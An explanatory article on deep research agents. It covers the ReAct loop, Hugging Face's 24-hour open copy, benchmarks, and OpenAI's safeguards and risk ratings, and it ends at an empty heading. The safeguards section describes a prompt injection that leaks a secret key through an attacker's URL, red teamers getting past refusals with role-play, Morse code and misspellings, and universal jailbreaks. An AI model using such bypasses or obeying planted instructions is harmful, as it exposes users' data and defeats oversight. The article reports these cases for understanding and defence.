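# Open-source versions of deep research agents and what their spread means for controlling research AI

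## What a deep research agent is made of

A deep research agent is an AI system that investigates a question through repeated searching, reading and reasoning, then writes an answer or a report with its sources. Its core is a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue a text. The model can only write, so software around it passes its search requests to a search engine, opens web pages and feeds the results back. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), in which the Chinese company Alibaba describes its own agent, estimates that a run takes tens of minutes and replaces several hours of human work. OpenAI launched a widely known commercial version on 2 February 2025, and outside programmers published a partial copy within about a day.

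Before deep research agents, the standard way to combine language models with search was retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches passages from a fixed collection and the model writes from them. According to Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Deep Research*, the main difference is that a developer fixes the steps of the older method in advance, while a deep research agent can choose each new query based on the last result. They also distinguish levels of ambition. An agent may return a short answer, write a structured report, or go on to propose hypotheses and run experiments, which they call a "full-stack AI scientist". OpenAI's product writes reports, while the AI Scientist from the Japanese company Sakana AI, whose code is public, aims at the last level.

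### One question, step by step

Most current search agents follow a pattern called ReAct, short for "reasoning" and "acting" (*OpenSeeker*, Du, Ye and colleagues, 2026). The pattern goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which gave a language model three commands for using Wikipedia. One returned the first five sentences of the article with a given title, or a list of similar titles if there was no such article. Another found the next sentence on the page that contained a given phrase, and the third submitted the answer.

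One of Yao and colleagues' examples starts with a question about the elevation of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. (An orogeny is an episode of mountain building.) First comes a "thought", a line of plain text that sets out a plan to find the orogeny, then the area, then the elevation. The first action is a search for the Colorado orogeny. The text that comes back, the "observation", doesn't mention an eastern sector, so the second action looks for that phrase on the same page and turns up the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" shows that the name covers two distinct regions, so the next search specifies the United States. The land there rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet, and the fifth action gives that range as the answer. They wrote this sequence by hand and put it in the model's instructions as a pattern to imitate. Given a new question, the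 model then produced thoughts and actions of the same form.

A thought has no effect on the outside world. It only adds text to the record, which the model reads before it writes the next step. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* writes the whole record, or trajectory, in effect as

H = (τ₀, a₀, o₀, τ₁, a₁, o₁, …, τₙ, aₙ)

where τ is a thought, a an action and o the observation that follows it; the last action, aₙ, is the finished answer. At each step the model draws its next thought and action from a probability distribution that depends on everything so far:

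(τₜ, aₜ) ~ π(· | Hₜ₋₁)

The "policy", written π, is the model's tendency to write one continuation rather than another, and training the agent means changing π. The program around the model, called the scaffold, carries out each action and appends the observation to the record.

Yao and colleagues also compared the loop with the same model reasoning from memory, examining by hand 50 right and 50 wrong answers from each method. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures from memory and none of the failures with the loop. Bad reasoning, including runs that got stuck repeating a step, caused 47% of the loop's failures, and searches that returned nothing useful caused another 23%. Overall accuracy on these questions was slightly lower with the loop (27.4% against 29.4%), but it was higher on a separate set of claims to verify (60.9% against 56.3%).

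Long investigations are also difficult because the record grows with every step and a model can read only a limited amount at once. In Alibaba's tests, the agent could make up to 128 tool calls on one question. In one of its two modes, it drops the full record and keeps only the question, a running summary, and the latest action and observation. *OpenSaC* (2026) describes how a single small program can also reduce the model's work by combining several operations that need no new decision from it, such as merging lists of search results or filtering passages.

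### The six layers and what copying each one takes

A finished product has six layers: the base model, the agent training, the scaffold, the search and browsing tools, the computing service that runs everything, and the safeguards. These layers can come from different makers. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of professional research tasks, tested a public scaffold from LangChain with a model from DeepSeek and web search from Tavily. Developers who replicate a system, meaning they independently rebuild what it does, can therefore copy some layers, rent others and leave some out.

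The base model supplies general knowledge and command of language. It is usually the most expensive layer to build from scratch, and most builders of open agents use an existing one. Alibaba's team and Du's academic group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University both started from versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model that anyone can download. It has about 30 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Other builders rent a closed model over the internet, and their agents work only as long as the model's maker allows them access.

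Agent training turns a general model into one that does research. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models*, contrast it with the hand-written workflow, in which a developer breaks the task into stages, writes a prompt for each and feeds every output into the next. A trained agent selects its own next action at each point. The training can have three stages:

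- continued pre-training on large amounts of synthetic agent data;
- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate chosen trajectories;
- reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and successful attempts earn a reward. In Alibaba's version the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else.

To copy this layer, a builder needs hard questions with known answers and good trajectories to imitate. The trajectories often come from another, usually stronger, model, and training on them is called distillation. The dataset can be small. Du and colleagues used 11,700 samples and a single training run, with no reinforcement learning. In the original ReAct experiments, a model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 3,000 successful trajectories, outperformed a model with 62 billion that had only examples in its prompt.

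The scaffold is ordinary software, and a small team can write a rough one in a day, but it still affects performance. In *DRBench Pro*, LangChain's scaffold scored 11.67 percentage points above the benchmark's own research program when both used the same DeepSeek model, though the comparison covered only 24 cases and did not match research budgets. The model matters too. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a comparison of AI agents, a public scaffold from Hugging Face answered 57.6% of a set of questions with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 62.8% with OpenAI's GPT-5. Alibaba's team chose the plain ReAct loop because it reasoned that elaborate hand-built structures go out of date as models improve. If that is right, copying a scaffold will become less useful over time, while copying a model will become more useful.

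A research agent uses tools to gather and process information. Alibaba's agent has Google search, Google Scholar, a page reader that uses a second model to extract information relevant to a stated goal, a Python interpreter for calculations, and a parser for files such as PDFs and videos. The original system relied on several internal Alibaba services, so the public release includes open substitutes, which the team reports reproduce the original results. To copy these tools, most builders need an account with a search provider. This gives the provider some control over the agent that the maker of a downloaded model no longer has.

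The computing service consists of the machines that run the model and the accounts through which people reach it. Anyone who copies an agent must own hardware, rent it or pay by use. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, running Hugging Face's scaffold once on 165 questions cost $1,686 with Claude Opus 4 (about $10 a question) and $185 with o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model (about $1 a question). The operator of a service also controls how much outsiders see. According to *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), Google's Gemini Deep Research provides only the addresses of the pages it visited and summaries of their content, while Alibaba's agent exposes its queries, the retrieved pages and its reasoning.

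Safeguards limit harmful use or harmful behaviour, and they can be part of any of the other layers. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, a scaffold can block certain sites, and the operator of a service can watch for misuse and close accounts. A copy of an agent can omit all of these safeguards and still find answers, and the usual benchmarks score only the answers. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses "safeguards" in a narrower sense, for blocking websites during testing so that the agent can't find the answers to its test questions online.

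### Open code, open weights and a fully open recipe

Developers use the word "open" for releases that make very different amounts public. Open code means that the scaffold is public. Anyone can read and change the code of Hugging Face's Open Deep Research, for example, but in the tests above it ran on a model owned by Anthropic or OpenAI. Those companies can still refuse a request or cut off a customer.

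When a model has open weights, as Tongyi DeepResearch does, anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own machines. Users do not have to go through a company, and the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. The training data may still be private. Alibaba's team says it released the model, the framework and "complete solutions", but Du and colleagues object that neither Alibaba nor the other companies with open-weight search models disclosed their training data, and call the result a "data moat". *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) reports a similar gap for WebExplorer, a smaller agent with public weights but no public training code or data.

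A fully open recipe includes the weights, the training data, the training code and the evaluation code, so that others can repeat the training. Pang and colleagues announce all of these for Glasseek, whose models have 4 and 9 billion parameters. Du and colleagues use the label less strictly, calling OpenSeeker "fully open-source" on the basis of its model and data. The difference between weights and recipe matters for controlling the technology because someone with the weights can use and adapt an existing agent, while someone with the recipe and enough computing power can train a new one on a better base model.

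### What the three benchmarks ask

Comparisons between open and closed agents rely on a few benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. One of them, *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), has 466 questions that are simple for a patient person with a browser. An easy one asks how many people the US National Institutes of Health website lists as enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne (90). A harder one includes a picture of a pint of ice cream and asks how far its butterfat content is above or below the federal standard (+4.6%). A question at the top level refers to a NASA photograph of two astronauts and asks which member of one man's astronaut group spent the least time in space, and how many minutes he spent there (White, 5876). The levels roughly follow the number of steps and tools a human annotator needed. In 2023, people answered 92% of the questions correctly,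 and GPT-4 with plug-ins answered 15%.

OpenAI's BrowseComp has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find on the web. Alibaba's team generated training questions for this kind of search. One describes, without naming them, an officer who governed a western North American territory, the mineral discovery he reported, the commemorative coin that followed and the mounted unit he commanded. It then asks which regiment that unit changed places with in the 1930s (the 12th Cavalry Regiment). Because every clue is a description, no obvious search phrase leads straight to the answer, and the agent must identify one thing before it can search for the next.

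*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) relies more on expert knowledge. It contains 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists and excludes those that leading models could already answer. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another is which syllables are closed in a verse of the Psalms, according to recent research on the medieval pronunciation of Hebrew. A quick web search is not supposed to be enough, so a good score probably depends heavily on the base model. Phan and colleagues caution that a high score would not by itself show that a model can do autonomous research. They also barred questions related to weapons of mass destruction, so the score provides little evidence about danger in that field.

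All three benchmarks grade a short final answer, not a long report, so an open agent could match OpenAI's on all of them and still write worse reports. Test-set leakage can also make scores misleading, because copies of benchmark questions and answers circulate on the web, where an agent may find them while searching.

### Confinement and differential development

Confinement means limiting who can use or rebuild a capability, for instance by keeping a model's weights secret or vetting its users. Differential development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Research agents are a test for both strategies because they run the same loop of thought, action and observation whatever the question. An agent can find and compare technical papers for a safety researcher studying deception in language models, a weapons developer looking for a production method, or an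 AI laboratory trying to train a stronger model. A better agent helps all of them, and access rules can distinguish between these users only where somebody still controls access.

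## OpenAI's deep research and the safeguards around it

OpenAI added deep research to ChatGPT on 2 February 2025. Users selected the feature in the message box and typed a question, and it produced a report with citations in 5 to 30 minutes. At first only Pro subscribers could use it, for up to 100 queries a month. Google had already released a feature with the same name in its Gemini chatbot in December 2024. The technology site Beebom, in *ChatGPT's New 'Deep Research' AI Agent Brings OpenAI Closer to AGI*, called the two products very similar and said the most notable difference was OpenAI's underlying model.

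### What OpenAI disclosed and what it kept

*Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI's launch announcement, describes the agent as a version of o3 optimised for web browsing and data analysis. o3, then unreleased, was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in a long private text before it answers. OpenAI trained the agent with "end-to-end" reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks. "End-to-end" means the training covered the whole investigation, so the model learned for itself to plan a search, turn back from a dead end and change direction when it found something unexpected. It also learned to run Python code for calculations and graphs.

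Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), a document describing the product's safety tests and protective measures, added that the company had made new browsing datasets to train the model. Some tasks had a known answer that a program could check, while others were open-ended and came with a rubric listing what a good response should contain. A second reasoning model graded each response against the answer or rubric, and its grades served as the reward.

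OpenAI did not publish the weights, training data or scaffold, and neither document gives the number of training tasks or the computing power used in training. Outsiders therefore knew what kind of training had worked but had none of the material to repeat it. The Hugging Face programmers who published the first open copy wrote their own scaffold around an existing model.

### The scores that others set out to match

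OpenAI reported that the agent averaged 67.36% on GAIA with one attempt at each question, up from the previous best of 63.64%. The gain was largest on the easiest questions and small on the middle level, where the agent scored 69.06% against 67.44%. When OpenAI ran every question 64 times and took the most common answer, the average rose to 72.57%. OpenAI also found that GAIA's answers had leaked widely onto the web and blocked several sites during the test.

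The improvement on Humanity's Last Exam looks much larger. Deep research answered 26.6% of the questions correctly, while OpenAI's o1 scored 9.1% and its o3-mini scored 13.0% on the questions without images. However, only deep research had a browser and Python, so the comparison does not separate the effect of a better model from that of the tools. The exam was larger at the time, with over 3,000 questions. OpenAI later reported that deep research scored 51.5% on BrowseComp.

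OpenAI warned at launch that the agent could invent facts, confuse rumours with authoritative information and fail to convey how uncertain it was. None of the three scores directly measures the last two weaknesses.

### Where each safeguard acts

OpenAI's safeguards act at several points between a user's request and the finished report. The first is post-training, which turns a general model into a product. OpenAI used safety data from o1 and new browsing examples to teach the model to refuse forbidden requests, withhold private details such as a home address even when they are online, and ignore instructions it finds on web pages. This is the only main safeguard in the model's weights, and the others are part of the software and service around it.

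The refusals worked well on ordinary requests but much less well under attack. On a standard set of forbidden requests, deep research avoided unsafe answers 97% of the time, compared with 99% for o1. On the hardest examples from an earlier campaign against o3-mini, the rate fell to 50%, compared with 62% for o1. OpenAI also hired outside "red teamers" to try to make the system misbehave, and they got past some refusals with role-play, euphemisms, Morse code and deliberate misspellings. One red teamer used deep research to find the social media channels of a group with a history of promoting violence.

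OpenAI uses a blocklist, which works outside the model, to guard against forbidden content and invasions of privacy, but it doesn't disclose what is on the list. Privacy is a particular worry with a research agent because it can combine scattered facts about a person, each harmless alone, into a detailed profile. On 55 handwritten test requests for personal data, the agent with the new protections followed OpenAI's policy 96% of the time, compared with 69% for a version without them, which OpenAI calls "rails free". On 200 machine-written requests, the figures were 98% and 78%.

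Output classifiers and filters act on text the model has already written. A classifier, usually a smaller model, labels the text as acceptable or not, and a filter can then block it. OpenAI lists both as measures against forbidden content but doesn't describe them or report separate test results, so outsiders can't judge how much they contribute.

OpenAI monitors accounts for abuse of deep research after release and can take action against users who break its rules. This can catch a pattern of abuse across requests that each look innocent, but it depends on every query passing through OpenAI's servers.

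The last main measure limits which web addresses the browser can open. The agent reads pages written by strangers, so an attacker can plant instructions on a page in the hope that the model will follow them, which is called a prompt injection. For example, if a user pastes in code containing a secret key and asks for help, an attacker could use a planted instruction to make the agent open an address on the attacker's site with the key written into it. The attacker could then read the key in the site's visitor log. OpenAI does not let deep research build or visit arbitrary web addresses, which blocks this attack even if the model follows the planted instruction. The Python tool runs in an isolated environment with no internet access.

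OpenAI tested whether the model would follow five kinds of planted instructions, such as one to answer "hacked" and another to recommend a certain website. Before the new training, text attacks succeeded between 1.5% and 4% of the time. Afterwards, four kinds never succeeded, and the fifth succeeded in one of 197 trials. Attacks that involved images had success rates of up to 18.5% before the training, and afterwards only one trial succeeded across all five kinds. The results against these simple attacks are encouraging, but OpenAI expects some real attackers to use more sophisticated attacks than those in its test set.

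### Four "medium" ratings

OpenAI also assessed the agent under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for catastrophic risks. At the time, the framework had four risk categories (cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy) and four risk levels, from low to critical. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or below after safety measures, and could continue developing one only if it rated high or below. Deep research rated medium in all four categories, and was the first OpenAI model to reach medium in cybersecurity.

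OpenAI ran these tests on two versions of the agent. The "pre-mitigation" version, which it never released, lacked the additional safety training, and the "post-mitigation" version was the one that users received. Testing both helps distinguish tasks a model cannot do from tasks it has been trained to refuse. OpenAI treats all the results as a lower bound on the agent's abilities, since more fine-tuning or a better scaffold could bring out more.

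#### Biology

In the most direct biological test, OpenAI asked the model for sensitive information about five stages in creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. OpenAI wrote the questions and detailed grading rubrics with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents. An earlier model graded the answers, after OpenAI had compared its grading with a biosecurity expert's. The pre-mitigation version scored above 20% at every stage without using the web. The released version refused so consistently that it scored 0% on the steps needed for physical success. The model evidently contained the knowledge, but safety training kept it from users in this test, and nobody outside OpenAI could retrain the weights.

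Other tests asked about laboratory work, where written knowledge often isn't enough. Several of them had human experts for comparison:

| Test | Deep research | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions, multiple choice | 55% (62% before mitigation) | Above the average human score |
| 108 questions on finding the error in a laboratory protocol, short answer | 27–28% | 42% median expert, 54% expert consensus |
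| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, the kind that people learn from practice or colleagues | Up to 72% | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile, 80% expert consensus |

The agent thus beat many specialists at choosing among written answers but fell well short of them when it had to explain for itself what had gone wrong. Browsing helped on the virology questions, and OpenAI attributes this to useful information the agent found online, because the questions and their solutions were not on the web.

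Experts from another organisation, Signature Science, tried to get the pre-mitigation version to design new threats. They found it better than o1 at connecting knowledge from separate sources. But across 31 scenarios it never reached the high level, and it gave no answer that was both novel and technically feasible. OpenAI concluded that deep research could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which is its definition of "medium". A model that could meaningfully help novices would be rated "high", and OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of that.

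#### Autonomy

The autonomy tests concern a different danger, that a model might improve AI systems by itself or acquire resources and operate without people. Deep research scored 78% on multiple-choice questions and 79% on coding problems from OpenAI's research engineer interviews. It also fixed 68% of 477 real software problems in a public benchmark, 20 percentage points more than o1.

One of the more realistic tests used changes that OpenAI's employees had made to the company's own code. The agent received the code as it stood before a change, with a description of what to do, and hidden tests checked its version. The agent beat o1 by 30%. OpenAI ran this test without browsing because it feared that its private code would leak onto the internet.

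The agent did much worse on 75 competitions in which entrants design and train machine-learning models, earning at least a bronze medal in 11% of them. OpenAI therefore rated it medium for its skill at well-specified programming and judged that it could not do the open-ended research required for a high rating. The interview problems also take about an hour, whereas a real research project takes a month to a year or more.

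These tests measure whether the model can do the work alone. They don't measure how much an agent that finds and compares papers speeds up a human AI researcher, although this is much closer to what deep research is for. A medium rating for autonomy is therefore weak evidence about how much the model helps researchers in this way.

#### Cybersecurity and persuasion

The cybersecurity tests were hacking puzzles in which the model had to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden string of text. With 12 attempts at each puzzle, the released agent solved 47% of the professional-level ones without browsing and 70% with it. When OpenAI examined the successful browsing runs, it saw that the agent had found published solutions in many of them. With those runs removed, the browsing agent's success rate on a single attempt at professional puzzles fell from 29.6% to 17.7%, and the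 difference between browsing and not browsing was within the margin of error. Because a research agent can find the answers to its own safety tests, its makers can easily overestimate its other skills.

Human judges rated the model's arguments as more persuasive than a random human's about 80 to 90% of the time. OpenAI still thought deep research was a poor tool for mass persuasion campaigns because it is slow, wordy and expensive to run.

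### A card after the launch

OpenAI published the system card for deep research on 25 February, 23 days after Pro users began using the feature. In a note added to its announcement on 3 February, OpenAI said that it had tested the model, rated it medium risk and put new protections in place. It promised to publish a full card when it extended access to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan, and they got the feature on the day the card came out.

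OpenAI says it completed its safety tests and reviews before the launch and used the following weeks for further probing. If so, the first users had a tested product. But because of the delay, outside researchers could not examine the evidence while the product was already in use. By the time they could, the first open copy had been public for about three weeks.

### From o3 to the current product

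In April 2025 OpenAI introduced a lighter version of deep research that ran on o4-mini and gave free users five queries a month. A larger change came on 17 July with ChatGPT agent, which combined deep research with Operator, an OpenAI agent that could click, type and fill in forms on websites. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the launch as "high" capability in biology and chemistry.

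The decision was a precaution. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it reasoned that a series of small improvements could take a model past the threshold even if none looked decisive. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested a version without refusals and found it roughly equal to o3 on tasks that gained little from searching. On ten hard biology questions that required a thorough literature search, the agent got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. The sample is small and hand-picked, but it suggests that the research function itself adds to the risk posed by the underlying model's knowledge.

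The rating brought stronger safeguards. A fast classifier checked all user messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answers for biological content. It passed anything relevant to a second model, which reasoned about whether the text was dangerous. On a deliberately difficult test set, the second model caught about 84% of the dangerous material, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI also searched conversations for signs of biological misuse, banned offenders and reserved the right to inform the police in extreme cases. It planned a less restricted version for vetted customers in fields such as biodefence.

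Before the release, the UK AI Security Institute found seven "universal" attacks over four rounds of testing, each a single method that works on many dangerous requests. OpenAI patched all seven. The institute could read the monitor's private reasoning and OpenAI's policy text, which an ordinary attacker can't. In a separate experiment, people without a background in biology took two quizzes on making biological agents, with or without ChatGPT agent. Average scores on one quiz were 50.5% with it and 44.7% without it. On the other, they were 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, so the results don't rule out a modest one.

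The conditions for release had also changed. In February, a rating above medium after safety measures were applied would have blocked the launch. By July, a "high" rating described the model's capabilities, and OpenAI could release a model with that rating if it judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This makes safety depend more on the monitors and account bans, which OpenAI can operate only on its own service. The "high" rating applied to ChatGPT agent, while the original deep research remained available as a separate menu option.

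On 10 February 2026 OpenAI let users limit deep research to websites they trust and connect the agent to other apps. It also replaced the underlying models, o3 and o4-mini, with GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2*. OpenAI presented the site restriction as a way to get better sources, but it should also keep out many pages where a stranger could plant instructions. In *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade*, The Decoder reported that o3, the original base model, would leave ChatGPT on 26 August 2026, though developers could still pay to use it for the time being.

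OpenAI's newer models have far surpassed the old BrowseComp score of 51.5%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.4% for GPT-5.5 and 90.1% for its Pro version. Exame's *ChatGPT fica melhor em ler fotos e comparar preços com GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, which reached ordinary ChatGPT conversations on 23 November 2026, scored 64.5%, against 54.4% for GPT-6. OpenAI used an internal variant of the test for that comparison, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

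Deep research has spread to other parts of OpenAI's service. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* record its arrival on 9 September 2026 in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, the company's coding tool, where it can turn its findings into a document, spreadsheet or presentation. In late November, OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT* described an agent that proposes a research plan for the user to edit and that can read from connected apps but not change anything in them. The page described the agent as running on "the latest models" without naming one, so readers could not tell from it which system card applied.

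## Hugging Face's Open Deep Research, built in 24 hours

On 4 February 2025, two days after OpenAI launched deep research, Hugging Face published an open imitation of it. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models, datasets and code, and also writes open software. Its announcement, *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025), describes a "24-hour mission" to reproduce OpenAI's results and release the framework needed to do so.

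The team concentrated on the scaffold, the software that guides a model through a search. It reasoned that powerful models were already free to download, but OpenAI had disclosed little about its own scaffold. The announcement describes OpenAI's product as one of the company's current language models plus an internal framework, but omits the training that OpenAI had described at launch.

In about a day, the team built a working agent, published its code, tested it on GAIA and released a live demo, without training a model or collecting training data. The agent's browser handled only text, not the visual appearance of pages, and the team reported results only on GAIA, whose questions have short answers.

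The team also had a head start. Hugging Face had already written the agent library the team used, and Clémentine Fourrier and Thomas Wolf, who co-wrote GAIA, worked there. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), a paper on Microsoft's open agent of that name, lists an entry called "HF Agents" that had scored 33.33% on GAIA's hidden test questions by October 2024. The 24 hours therefore show how quickly an experienced team could combine and adapt existing parts.

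The demo worked much less well than the benchmark score might suggest. Users who commented on the announcement described queues of more than 100 people, followed by an error. In one case the agent had collected more text than its model could read at once, and tried to send it 419,624 tokens (the word fragments that models process) when the limit was 128,000. Another user's request reached 709,582 tokens.

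### Actions written as Python

The team used "code agents" from the smolagents library. Most agents at the time wrote each action in JSON, a structured text format. A JSON action names one tool and its inputs, for example `{"tool": "phone_price", "country": "Japan"}`. The scaffold runs that one tool and then calls the model again. A code agent instead writes a short Python program. Each tool is a function the program can call, and the scaffold runs the whole program before calling the model again.

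Hugging Face illustrates the difference with an example from a 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues, which The Decoder's *Hugging Face works to replicate OpenAI's Deep Research capabilities* also describes. The task is to compare the price of a smartphone in different countries. Suppose there are four countries, and each one requires an exchange rate, a local price and a tax calculation. With one JSON action per step, the model needs 12 steps and has to copy numbers from earlier results into later actions. A code agent can do the same work in one:

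```python
for country in ["Germany", "India", "Japan", "US"]:
    rate = exchange_rate(country)
    price = phone_price(country)
    print(country, add_tax(price * rate, country))
```

The loop repeats the three operations for each country, and the variables `rate` and `price` carry the numbers from one line to the next.

Fewer steps also mean less reading, because the model reads the record again at every step. If the record starts at 2,000 tokens and each result adds 100, the JSON agent reads this much while it makes its 12 calls:

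12 × 2,000 + 100 × (0 + 1 + … + 11) = 30,600 tokens

The code agent reads 2,000 tokens before it writes its program. Both then need one more call to turn the results into an answer.

The savings are smaller on real tasks. Wang and colleagues found that code agents needed 30% fewer steps on average, and Hugging Face estimates that this makes a run about 30% cheaper. One reason is that a research agent's next step often depends on what it has just read. In *Build a deep research agent*, a course lesson that uses smolagents, the task is to find the world's ten most visited museums and the temperature at each location. The model can't write a loop over the museums until it has identified them. After that, one program can run all ten temperature searches. Code's advantage also shrinks if a JSON agent can call several independent tools at once.

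Code has other advantages for an agent. A program can use existing Python libraries, and models are trained on a great deal of code. An agent can also store an image or a sound recording in a variable and use it again several steps later. With JSON, the model has to name the file and keep track of it for later steps.

When Hugging Face switched the same setup from code to JSON to test how much the format mattered, its score on GAIA fell from 55.15% to 33%. The drop is too large to be chance, but the team seems not to have redesigned the rest of the agent for JSON. Magentic-One, whose browsing agent chooses one action at a time, had already reached 46%. The test is therefore good evidence that this scaffold depended on code, but weaker evidence that a well-designed JSON agent would do as badly.

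### The borrowed parts

Hugging Face took two important tools from Magentic-One: a simple text browser and a "text inspector" that reads files in various formats. It changed them little because it wanted the highest score with the least complexity. *My Notes on Open Deep Researcher* (2025), a developer's walkthrough of the code, reports that a manager agent that writes Python directs a second agent that operates the browser, and that each has a step limit.

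Magentic-One is more elaborate. Its lead agent, the Orchestrator, directs four others that browse the web, read files, write code and run it. The Orchestrator keeps one list of facts, guesses and plans, and another of progress. Before each step, it checks whether the team is repeating itself, among other things, and chooses which agent acts next. If the team stalls more than twice, it works out what went wrong and writes a new plan.

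Fourney and colleagues measured what each part contributed by removing it and running the system on GAIA again. Without the file reader, performance fell by 39%, the largest drop from removing any one agent. Many of GAIA's middle-level questions come with an attached file, and an agent that can't open the file often can't answer the question. A ready-made file reader was therefore probably very useful to a team with only one day.

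Hugging Face used a text-only browser, which was weaker than Magentic-One's browsing agent. Fourney and colleagues describe that agent as controlling a real browser, looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. The Hugging Face team said that fully matching OpenAI would require something closer to OpenAI's Operator. The project's instruction page, *Open Deep Research*, lists the paid service SerpApi as one option for web searches.

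### Ninety-one questions out of 165

GAIA has a validation set with public answers and a test set with hidden answers. Hugging Face tested its agent on the validation set and gives OpenAI's score for the same set. The original GAIA paper counts 166 validation questions, but later papers count 165. *Agent KB* (2025) divides the 165 into 53 easy, 86 intermediate and 26 hard questions. OpenAI's scores on the three levels (74.29%, 69.06% and 47.6%) average exactly 67.36% when weighted by the number of questions in each, which supports the smaller count.

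*Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (2025) gives Magentic-One's validation score more precisely, as 46.06%. The percentages correspond to these numbers of questions:

| Agent | Score on validation set | Correct answers out of 165 |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, JSON actions | 33% | about 54 |
| Magentic-One | 46.06% | 76 |
| Hugging Face, code actions | 55.15% | 91 |
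| OpenAI deep research | 67.36% | about 111 |

The share of the gap between Magentic-One and OpenAI that Hugging Face closed is

(55.15 − 46.06) / (67.36 − 46.06) = 9.09 / 21.30 ≈ 43%

In other words, it gained 15 of the 35 questions that separated the older open agent from OpenAI's.

This figure is less precise than it looks, because 165 questions is a small sample. The formula that Fourney and colleagues use for the uncertainty of their own scores gives a 95% margin of

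1.96 × √(0.5515 × 0.4485 / 165) ≈ 0.076

or 7.6 percentage points either way. Even if the other two scores were exact, the share of the gap closed could be anywhere from about 7% to 78%. The lead over Magentic-One is also within the margin of error for a difference between two such scores, which is about 10.7 points. A comparison of the two agents question by question could be more conclusive.

Scores on public questions may also be too high, since developers can see the answers while they adjust their agents. Magentic-One's best score on GAIA's 300 hidden questions was 38%, 8 points below its score on the public validation questions. Fourney and colleagues found a smaller drop on another benchmark, from 35.1% on the tasks they had used for debugging to 30.5% on tasks they had set aside, which they attribute to at least mild overfitting. Hugging Face acknowledged that nobody knew how OpenAI's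 agent would do on GAIA's hidden questions, which was also true of its own agent.

Some press reports overstated the result. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's powerful 'Deep Research' upgrade got an open source replica* said the copy had "already matched" OpenAI's benchmark performance, but the same article gives scores of 55.15% for the copy and 67.36% for OpenAI. It also says the scores reflect 450 questions, roughly the size of the whole benchmark. LatestLY's *Hugging Face Releases ‘Open Deep Research’ Agent As Open-Source* (2025) quotes an employee's post giving 54%, apparently from slightly earlier in the project.

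### The model was OpenAI's o1

The best run used o1, a closed OpenAI model. Hugging Face had copied the scaffold, but the model that planned the searches and interpreted the results still came from OpenAI. LatestLY reported that o1 powered the agent, and in *Researchers Replicate OpenAI’s Hot New AI Tool in 24 Hours*, Tangermann cites project leader Aymeric Roucher as saying that it "worked well" with o1 and that open-R1, an open model Hugging Face was developing, might soon work better.

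The Decoder, by contrast, mistakenly wrote that Hugging Face relied on open-source language models and called this a key difference from OpenAI. The mistake is understandable, because the announcement's text does not name the model behind the 55.15% and cites DeepSeek R1 at the start as a powerful open model. But further down, it lists switching to open models such as R1 among the things the team still wanted to try. The demo's error messages also came from OpenAI's servers.

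The score is therefore weak evidence of what people could have achieved in February 2025 without a closed model. Hugging Face hoped that anyone could run such an agent at home with a model of their choice, and the public code allowed this. But a user who wanted the published performance had to pay OpenAI for access to o1.

The choice of model may also explain part of the improvement over Magentic-One, though Hugging Face attributed most of it to code actions. In Fourney and colleagues' tests, Magentic-One scored 32.33% on the hidden questions with GPT-4o alone and 38% when o1-preview, an early version of the o1 model Hugging Face used, took over planning and coding.

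The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, published in October 2025, tested the same scaffold with different models. The scaffold scored 55.8% with o4-mini, almost exactly what Hugging Face had reported with o1. With GPT-5 it scored 62.8%, still below OpenAI's score from February. OpenAI's training may have given its agent an advantage that a newer general model did not fully make up for. However, the difference from OpenAI's score is within the margin of error, and the testers could afford only a single run in most cases.

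Individuals can afford to experiment with the scaffold if they use a cheaper model. eax6's *Open Deep Research Optimization Report* describes an outside attempt to improve the agent's prompts, in which running the whole validation set with the small model gpt-4o-mini cost about $55, or 33 cents a question.

Other open scaffolds came closer to OpenAI's score within months. In June 2025, *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* reported 64.24% for OpenHands-Versa, an open agent with a browser that can process images as well as text. By the same calculation, that closes about 85% of the original gap. The agent used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is also a closed model. Both the browser and the model differed from Hugging Face's, so the result doesn't show which of them raised the score.

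### Other scaffolds of early 2025

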